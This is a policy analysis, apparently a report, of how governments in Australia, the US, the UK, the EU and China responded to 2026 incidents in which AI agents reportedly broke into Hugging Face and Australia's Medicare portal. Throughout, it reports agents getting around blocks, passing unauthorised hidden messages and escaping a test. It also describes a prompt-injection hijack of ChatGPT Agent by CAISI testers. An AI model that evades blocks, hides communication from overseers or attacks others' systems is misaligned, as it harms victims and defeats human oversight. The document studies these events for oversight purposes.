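Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, revealed the Medicare breach while in New York for the UN General Assembly. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council the same day. The breach gave diplomats a timely example of the subject, but a briefing does not commit anyone to act.

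Australia's response went further. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he apologised, promised to notify victims immediately in future, and said OpenAI would support a legal duty to report breaches. He also described the breaches as "not super sophisticated". He presumably meant to reassure people, but the remark suggests that the government's websites were poorly secured.

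On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies, but did not publish its findings. Some headlines overstated the recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post, is headed "Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting", but it quotes a recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Albanese went further than the review, saying that national standards due by the end of the year would make notification compulsory. The government also plans to create a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties, and to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

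One recommendation was to consider an offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing serious harm. Australia already has a similar law for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials. A prosecutor has to prove only that somebody paid the bribe on the company's behalf, not that the company's leaders wanted it, and the company can defend itself by showing that it had adequate safeguards. An equivalent for AI would avoid the problem Ohm described to the senators. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said companies should not be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded".

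In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called on 14 September for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. The committee had opened its inquiry the year before and was concerned with human rights in general, so its call was not really a response to the summer's attacks.

### What officials thought the problem was

Officials who were all talking about the same attacks described quite different problems:

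| The problem, as the speaker described it | Example | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems act outside their instructions | Lieu: people must be able to turn off agents "that go rogue" | A power to shut systems down |
| AI companies sell faulty products | Hawley: "they're a product" | Liability for damage |
| AI companies behave badly | Albanese: OpenAI took "way too long" to report | Reporting duties and penalties |
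| The United States could fall behind China | Johnson: "we will lose the race to China" | Little new regulation |

Lieu came closest to describing a loss of control. Albanese also gave a fair summary of misalignment when he said the agent had run into blocks on the Medicare portal, found a way around them, and "didn't accept 'no' for an answer, if you like". His "if you like" suggests he knew this was a figure of speech. His agencies had by then been studying the breach for more than a week, so his description may reflect good briefing more than prior knowledge.

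Hawley's comparison of AI to faulty products works better in law than in engineering, because a misaligned model may have no faulty part to replace. A court can decide who should pay for damage without knowing exactly what went wrong inside a product, so Hawley could be right about liability even if he misunderstands the technology. He imagines agents crashing a hospital's emergency room or shutting down a bank, and victims could sue in those cases. But his letter also cited researchers who think AI may kill everyone, and lawsuits would not help in that case.

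Complaints about OpenAI's conduct are weak evidence that the officials making them understand AI. It takes no knowledge of AI to see that three months is too long to wait before telling a government about a break-in, and the complaint would be the same if a human employee had done it. Even if a developer reported every incident within the hour, its agents could still attack other people's computers.

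Some of the officials who talked about China may have understood the danger. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 5% chance that American developers lose control of an AI system, and a 30% chance that China gains a decisive military lead if they slow down. She could oppose new rules even after reading every report on the Hugging Face attack. Someone who had never heard of misalignment might give the same speech. Johnson said that lawmakers should not panic and should treat AI as they had treated earlier technologies, which could be a considered view or a way to avoid the subject. Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, acknowledged "the fears that come along with" AI before saying that the country must continue to innovate. None of these speakers explained what the United States would gain by being first to build a system it could not control. They most need to answer that question to support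 their argument, and it is a better test of their understanding than their opposition to regulation.

Alarm can be just as shallow. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wrote that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously", but that remark doesn't explain what worried him. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called it "insane" to continue building a technology that many experts say nobody can control. He may understand the experts' reasons well, but his remark gives only their conclusion. Some news coverage also exaggerated. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026), a local television report, described thousands of agents breaking out of OpenAI's lab, whereas Krishnan's report on the hearing put the number in the hundreds.

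The timing also suggests that headlines mattered. OpenAI disclosed the attack in July and published a detailed account in August, but many lawmakers spoke up only after Coxon's post spread online in September. The post contained little about the attack that they could not have learned earlier. Congress was on its summer break for much of this time, which may partly explain the delay. Schumer's demand for a classified briefing is more encouraging than most of the statements, because he was asking for information that senators did not have.

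These remarks are a poor sample of official opinion. Congress has 535 voting members, and reporters mostly quoted those who said something striking.

### The election and the bills

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Starting in January, they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

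Several of the election's winners had campaigned for strict AI rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws; Abdul El-Sayed, who wants to ban superintelligence; and William Lawrence, who called for a pause in AI development. After the election, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

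By early December members had introduced or drafted a long list of bills. These bear most directly on loss of control:

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Would it have covered the Hugging Face attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Make developers keep the ability to shut systems down, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown | Probably not |
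| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require incident reports and independent audits, and let the Commerce Department suspend a model | Reporting probably, suspension doubtful |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Make developers and operators liable for hacking by agents | Probably, but only after the damage |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban the release of superintelligence, and pause advanced AI until a safety agency exists | It would have paused the work that led to the attack |

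The AI Kill Switch Act would probably have missed the year's two best-known attacks, the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill counts an incident only if it happens outside "structured testing", and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The system must also have cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so an unreleased model would not qualify. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, and the Medicare breach occurred while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model.

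Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so they had probably written most of it before they knew how the attack began. An exemption for testing also makes some sense, because nobody wants a company to file a report each time a model misbehaves inside a sealed environment. But an agent that escapes from a test is no longer in a sealed environment. The sponsors could fix this by amending the bill to end the exemption as soon as an agent reaches somebody else's computer. If the bill passes without this change, that will be fairly good evidence that Congress took the shutdown power seriously but did not study the incident.

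The FRONTIER Act handles this better because it would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development or internal use of a model as well as its release. But the secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", and an official could reasonably have decided that the Hugging Face attack, in which nobody was hurt, did not meet that standard.

The Sanders bill, by contrast, may be too broad. It defines superintelligence partly by abilities such as getting into secured systems without authorisation, speeding up AI research, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents have already broken into secured systems. Depending on how many of the criteria a system must meet, the ban could apply to models far weaker than what most people mean by superintelligence.

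### Why there was still no federal law

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these bills. Leading members of both parties had said they wanted to do something about AI, so lack of concern was not the main reason.

Both parties were divided. Republicans Hawley, Cruz, Moran and Luna wanted some kind of action, while the president and the Speaker opposed it or were at least inclined against it. Democrats split between Sanders, who wants a pause, and colleagues who prefer safety reviews or mandatory reporting. In a legislative framework published in March, the White House asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about AI, according to AP. None of those five aims deals with an AI system that escapes control, so a Democrat who follows the framework to win Trump's signature might end up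 with a law that does little about the summer's attacks.

The hardest dispute to resolve is over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Suppose California requires developers to have an audit every year and Congress requires one every three years. If the federal rule is a ceiling, California can't demand more, and the annual audits stop. If it is a floor, the annual audits continue, and only states with weaker rules have to change.

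A June draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained at the time that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, but Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. In the Senate, negotiators wanted both a power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

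Neither side is giving way on whether states could go further than a federal AI law. Developers would benefit from a federal law mainly by having one set of rules instead of fifty, and a floor would remove much of that benefit because states could still add stricter rules. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, so they have less reason than before to give up states' power to regulate AI. Lieu has said he would reject a ceiling, which would bar stricter state rules. Lawmakers can disagree about this even when they agree completely about how AI could escape control.

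Congress also had little time. When it returned on 14 September, the House had four working days left before its members went home to campaign. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass by 3 January. Lieu hoped to pass his before then, but it was still in committee in late November. Committees also resist giving up authority, and many have a claim to AI because it affects security, jobs, energy and consumer protection. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own powers.

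Companies also lobbied hard, though it is hard to tell what effect this had. OpenAI said it had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties. It publicly supports mandatory national rules, so we can't assume it used those meetings to argue against regulation. But a company can sincerely want a law and still try to weaken the parts that would restrict it most. AP reports that it remains unclear how much oversight the developers would accept.

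In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that favours light national rules over a patchwork of state laws. Brockman himself now calls for shared limits on superintelligence. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Wiener and El-Sayed demanded strict rules and still won, but an incumbent may avoid the subject because she doesn't want a well-funded opponent. Nobody has shown that money stopped any particular bill.

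The new majorities will make only some of this easier. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats will have to persuade at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding the veto would take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

The AI measure with the best chance of passing before January was a set of limits on chip exports, which had little to do with rogue agents. After a scandal over suspected Chinese spying engulfed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November, members of both parties rushed to add the limits to the annual defence bill. Johnson and Jeffries both supported them. Congress can evidently move quickly on AI when the threat is a foreign rival, a kind of threat it already knows how to think about.

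### How well the warning worked

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its agents' past behaviour, a review it began partly because of the July attack on Hugging Face. Without that attack, Australia might never have learned that an agent had broken into a government website in June.

Albanese called the Medicare breach minor, yet within seven weeks of revealing it he had promised a regulator, safety standards and possibly a new criminal offence. Australia had advantages that the United States lacked. The victim was the government itself, the culprit was a foreign company, and a prime minister with a majority in the lower house can usually get a bill through that house. Australia also has no leading AI developer, so its ministers had less reason to worry about losing an AI race. So far they have only made promises, and they could weaken these before passing a law.

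In the United States, the attacks persuaded some lawmakers and gave others a case to cite, but only Coxon's resignation made AI risk a major topic in Congress. This fits Holly Elmore's view that people take warning from a disaster only if they already know what it means. Coxon told lawmakers what the attack meant. Some of them may have believed him because he was leaving a well-paid industry to say it. That is a sensible reason to listen to him, but it doesn't mean they understood his argument.

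Congress had passed no law by early December, four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, but that was too soon to call the warning a failure. Congress took about eleven months to tighten drug laws after the thalidomide scandal broke, which was quick by historical standards. Thalidomide had also left thousands of children disabled, whereas few voters could point to anyone the agents had harmed. But AI is changing much faster than medicines did in 1962, so even a law passed that quickly might arrive late.

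There is little sign so far that the attacks made matters worse by convincing governments that AI agents are powerful weapons and that they need more of them. Most politicians who wanted to race with China in September already wanted to before the attacks, and the developers asked for a slower pace. The warning could still have had that effect, just as the launch of Sputnik made matters worse for those who hoped for restraint.

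The House's new AI caucus plans to respond quickly to AI incidents by working out what caused them and advising Congress on what to do. That would have helped in July, when Lieu and Moran produced a bill before anyone had explained the attack. But the caucus intends to draw on its members' contacts in government, the intelligence agencies and the AI industry. Unless the law changes, the company whose agents caused an incident will still decide how much to disclose.

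## What governments can detect and stop

Governments learned about the rogue agents of 2026 from the companies that ran them or from the victims, sometimes weeks late. Some governments already require developers by law to report dangerous incidents, and a few employ people who can test models themselves. But most of these powers apply only once a company releases a model or somebody gets hurt. The attacks on Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal came from tests of unreleased models and injured nobody.

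The table sets out the main powers in early December 2026.

| | Who in government may test a model before release | Who must hear about an incident, and how soon | Who may order a halt | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nobody, under any AI law | Nobody, under any AI law | Testing agreements since 2024, executive order since 2 June 2026 |
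| California (SB 53) | Nobody | The Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nobody | 1 January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Nobody | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Nobody | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| European Union (AI Act) | Nobody, but the European Commission may test a model that is already on the market | The Commission, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, if the developer follows the EU's code of practice | The Commission may restrict or withdraw a model within the EU | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
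| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | Nobody, under any AI law | Nobody, under any AI law | Institute founded in November 2023 |
| China | The Cyberspace Administration, before a public launch | The authorities, usually within 4 hours, for serious cyber incidents of any kind | Regulators may suspend a public service | Review since August 2023, reporting since November 2025 |

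An American official who needed to stop a rogue agent quickly would have to call its developer. That would usually work, because developers don't want rogue agents either, but it would fail if the developer disagreed about the danger or had lost control of the agent. The official could then try emergency powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. For example, a 1934 law lets a president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, but no president has used it on an AI data centre.

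Powers that depend on one president can also disappear with the next. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the time of the Korean War, to make developers tell the government about their largest models and the results of safety tests. President Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office.

China has come closest to giving its officials the power Frances Kelsey had over thalidomide, which was to block a product before it went on sale. A company has to pass a security review before it can offer most generative AI services to the public, but the review mainly covers what a model says. Under technical rules from 2024, companies are supposed to check that their models refuse to answer at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, many of them political. A model could pass that test and still break into other people's computers.

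### California's definition

California's law names loss of control directly. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists it among the possible dangers of advanced AI, next to AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. The law covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", which are of four kinds:

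1. Somebody steals, changes or gets into a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, including an incident in which a model evades its developer's control.
3. A loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
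4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit the first three, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. It might fit the fourth. OpenAI's agents left one another messages that the company had not allowed, and the test was meant to measure hacking, so the exception for tests may not apply. But OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the agents broke rules without deceiving anyone. The Medicare breach fits the fourth even less well, since it mainly affected a website rather than OpenAI's monitoring.

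California requires a loss of control to be reported only if it has hurt somebody or involved a particular kind of deception. A similar rule in aviation would not have required the United Airlines crew that narrowly missed a mountain in 1974 to report it.

The 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. If the law had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it told Australia. But the report would have gone to an emergency office in California, and the law doesn't require anyone to tell the victim. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California may share such reports with state agencies and the federal government, and that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

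SB 53 is more useful for monitoring what companies do with models before release. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Their frameworks must also cover the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company, where the trouble of 2026 began. But a developer can choose a different "reasonable schedule" for the summaries, and the state doesn't receive the evidence behind them. Officials also can't test the models to check the summaries.

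Governments may instead hear about a danger from employees. The law protects staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general or federal authorities, so a worried researcher does not have to resign in public, as Jacob Coxon did, to be heard. It protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage these risks. An engineer on another team who happened to find a hidden message board might not qualify.

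Fines are small compared with the revenue of large companies. The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. A company that size would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

### Audits and New York's law

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers hire outside auditors every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have begun only in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly committee that analysed the bill. The version that became law requires a large developer only to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so. Legislators in California and Illinois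 considered audit requirements again in 2026.

METR and Redwood Research had to take OpenAI's word that it had fixed the weaknesses they found. An audit would help with this problem. But an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own rules will pass a company that follows weak ones. If a developer's protocol doesn't cover agents that communicate in secret, the auditor may have no reason to look for them.

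New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. The Department of Financial Services will run the office that receives the reports. The department has required banks and insurers to report cyberattacks within 72 hours for years, so its staff at least have experience with late and evasive reports.

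### The European code

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the evaluator Apollo Research point out that the code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which developers have to assess and reduce. The code describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Unlike the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, this includes cases where people can regain control, so developers have to consider brief failures as well as permanent ones. That is a much better way to catch problems early than waiting for an injury, as California does.

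The code also sets deadlines for a developer's first report of an incident: two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five if it is a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of the company), ten if somebody dies, and fifteen if it causes other serious harm.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or take it off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million in California.

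These are the strongest powers in any democracy that has a law on frontier AI, but the AI Act leaves a large gap because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. The tests behind the Hugging Face and Medicare attacks would probably have fallen into that gap. A model that the Commission withdraws in Europe can also keep running on a server in Texas. The Commission had held these powers for only four months by early December, so it is too soon to say how willing it is to use them.

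### Voluntary testing in the United States

The American government relies on agreements with developers. Its testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share models with it in 2024, under Biden, and in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to reviews before release, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says CAISI's tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

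On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that builds on this arrangement, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Under the order, none of this authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

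The order does not deal with loss of control, though the NSA's test is relevant to it. The NSA could have learned from a test of hacking ability that OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face, but not that they would do it without being asked.

The 30 days of access may also come too late, because a developer may have used a model internally for months before it is ready to share it with partners. If the model attacks somebody's computers during testing, as OpenAI's did, the government may not get access until after the attack. The access period could also be much shorter, since 30 days is the maximum and a developer can decline to give access at all.

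The Decoder reports that OpenAI has called for a stricter, binding national framework that would require CAISI to test the most powerful models before release, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Voluntary tests may not be enough even if the largest developers all want compulsory ones and would take part anyway, because the developer most likely to cause trouble is one that falls behind and decides it can't spare 30 days.

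### What a government's own experts add

Britain has no frontier AI law, but it has one of the best-staffed government testing teams. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, many of them from leading AI companies and universities, and a budget of about £66 million a year. Congress gave CAISI's predecessor $10 million in 2024, roughly an eighth as much.

These teams find things that companies miss. OpenAI let both institutes test ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser and other tools on a person's behalf, and described the results in September 2025. CAISI found two new security flaws, but OpenAI's engineers at first thought the product's other defences made them useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent through text it reads, and took control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the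 flaws within one business day. A law requiring OpenAI to publish a safety report would not have revealed the flaws, because OpenAI didn't know about them.

When a company describes an incident as unsophisticated, as OpenAI did at the Australian inquiry, in-house experts can also help the minister judge whether that is true and whether it matters. But their expertise is of little use if nobody forwards them the company's email, as Australia's AI Safety Institute found.

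Testers who depend on a company's goodwill also have limited leverage. In 2024 Google signed an international pledge to involve outside evaluators where appropriate, but it gave the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model in March 2025. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the pledge, and Google denied it. Nobody can settle such a dispute under a voluntary system. An institute may also hesitate to publish harsh findings about a company whose next model it hopes to test.

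Britain has experts who can test AI models, but it can't require companies to give them access. California can require companies to submit reports but can't test a model to check them. The European Commission can in principle require reports and test models, though it has less testing experience than Britain.

### The new American task force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The force will consult AI companies, critical infrastructure operators, and consumer and religious groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

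Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. If that period began with the announcement, it ends in early February 2027. The force's charter includes a review of how the government learns about hacks and other AI incidents, which is the right thing to examine after a summer in which OpenAI chose when to disclose them. But the charter also asks for ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", so the force isn't meant to propose new powers. Existing powers include neither a general duty to report AI incidents nor the ability to stop a model.

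Clayton's lack of a background in the technology industry, noted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), may matter less than it seems because he used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, where he would have seen how a regulator gets reluctant companies to disclose bad news. The SEC, however, could punish companies that hid it. The job he has accepted is a bigger worry. He told The Wall Street Journal that "The risk of not being first is high", and that being first would help the United States deal with AI's other risks. A task force with that priority could recommend good reporting rules, but it would probably reject any rule that slowed American developers down.

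### Plans for an emergency

If an AI system escaped control, a government would need to know who decides what. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, found very little work on how to respond to a loss of control, and says the most relevant studies had appeared within the previous year. They include two 2025 studies by the think tank RAND. One sets out a framework for emergency preparedness, which stresses that organisations need to prepare in advance and coordinate with one another. The other argues that governments urgently need to start planning, and outlines the institutions they would need to set up first.

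Stix and colleagues found that officials lack something more basic, a definition of loss of control they can act on. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defined it so broadly that it covers any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions, even an agent that runs to the wrong spot for a coin. California's law is much narrower and requires an injury or worse. An emergency official would get constant false alarms under the bill's definition, but might get no warning under California's until it was too late.

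Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead. In a "deviation", a system causes some harm but people can contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very expensive, to stop. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Stix and colleagues separate the first two by the level of economic damage at which American agencies treat an event as a national one. The Hugging Face attack would be a deviation, so an official using this scale could take it seriously without calling it a catastrophe. The scale is less useful during an incident, when nobody yet knows how much damage the system will do.

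They also argue that society is very likely to face a threat of loss of control eventually. Even if researchers solved misalignment, they say, ordinary malfunctions could still cause one once AI systems have enough access and resources. This repeats the argument from a small yearly chance and has the same weakness. But their conclusion that governments need emergency plans doesn't depend on this argument, because governments also plan for unlikely disasters, such as collapsed buildings in cities far from any fault line.

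Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents from cases in which an AI system deliberately resists. For accidents, such as many automated systems driving one another out of control, he recommends automatic cut-offs that officials agree on in advance, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. If a system resists, governments would escalate deliberately, from closer monitoring to disconnecting networks. The most extreme step would be to shut down power supplies, accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse.

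Somebody would have to order the shutdown. Suppose a minister hears that an AI system is copying itself across hundreds of data centres, and that cutting them off would also take down hospital records and card payments. She needs someone she trusts to confirm the report, legal authority to act, and the phone numbers of people who can cut the connections. She also has to know how long the hospitals can manage on paper. If her government has settled these things beforehand, she can decide within the hour, but otherwise she may spend that hour finding out whether she has the legal authority to act.

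Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and says that a response should still work even if they function poorly. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because OpenAI took weeks to notice the Medicare breach, and nobody can contain an agent they haven't noticed. His claim is more plausible for the extreme incidents he cares most about, which should often be easier to spot, but responding at that stage would be far more expensive.

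No government seems to have published a plan specifically for loss of control, or to have announced that it has rehearsed one. The closest examples are about other dangers. In 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA ran two exercises with AI companies, both of which assumed human attackers, and in January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information about attacks on AI systems. China's general national emergency plan, revised around the same time, mentions AI security incidents alongside other threats to networks and data.

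Some governments may have secret plans. Secrecy makes some sense if the plans might be used against an AI system that can read the internet, but then the hospitals and power companies that would have to live through a shutdown can't prepare for it.

### A line to Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries have reached, and says the Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president.

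Trump and Xi started again in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which promise a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The main difference is that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and China calls it AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. On 16 November, the United States tightened its limits on remote access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, and Xi called for coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump,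 calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

An incident channel could be very valuable. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company's control system while looking for data, Chinese officials might see that the attack came from the United States but be unable to tell whether the American military had ordered it. A call within a few hours, with technical details they could check, might stop them from retaliating. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for much the same reason, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their leaders' messages travelled.

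The American president can make that call only if he knows what happened, and no general federal law requires the company to tell him. California's law might give the company 15 days to report to the state, or might not apply because nobody has been hurt. The channel therefore depends on a domestic reporting requirement that doesn't yet exist. China sets shorter deadlines for reporting serious cyber incidents, which might help its officials if the rules cover incidents that a Chinese company causes abroad.

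Both sides would also have to answer each other's calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America expects limited results from the dialogue but told ThePrint that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important start. That seems right, especially if officials use the channel for minor incidents first, so that they learn what a normal report looks like before they have to judge an alarming one.

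### The danger of writing rules too early

Governments that act early may choose the wrong remedy. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is much harder to change.

The European Union's experience supports him. The Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and built it around uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and lawmakers had to add a chapter on such models while already negotiating the rest. If they had passed the law two years earlier, it would have missed the systems people now worry about most. Thresholds based on computing power could date just as badly. Developers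 keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing power, so a model below California's threshold of 10^26 operations may soon do what only models above it can do today.

A common reply is that some measures are useful however dangerous AI turns out to be. A few years of incident reports will show whether AI is fairly harmless or becoming more dangerous. If it is fairly harmless, a sceptical minister can cite the reports when she repeals stricter rules. A team of experts is also useful in either case, because it can change what it tests for as models change, without waiting for a new law.

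This reply is mostly convincing, but even a reporting duty can be badly designed. California's early law, for example, seems wrong to leave out most near misses. Too many trivial reports would also make the serious ones hard to find, and officials who receive sensitive details about a company's models have to protect them from theft. Still, these mistakes are easy to fix. California's legislators could add near misses with a short amendment, whereas a government that had banned the wrong kind of model might have to make up for years of lost work.

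Reports and experts can't halt an AI system, so someone also needs the power to do that. The worry about haste is stronger here, because an official could use that power too readily or to punish a company the government dislikes. A narrower power would limit the damage. For example, an official could order a pause of a few days when a system has gained access to computers without permission, and a judge would have to approve any extension. The official would only have to decide whether the system had gained that access, without judging whether AI might one day end the world.
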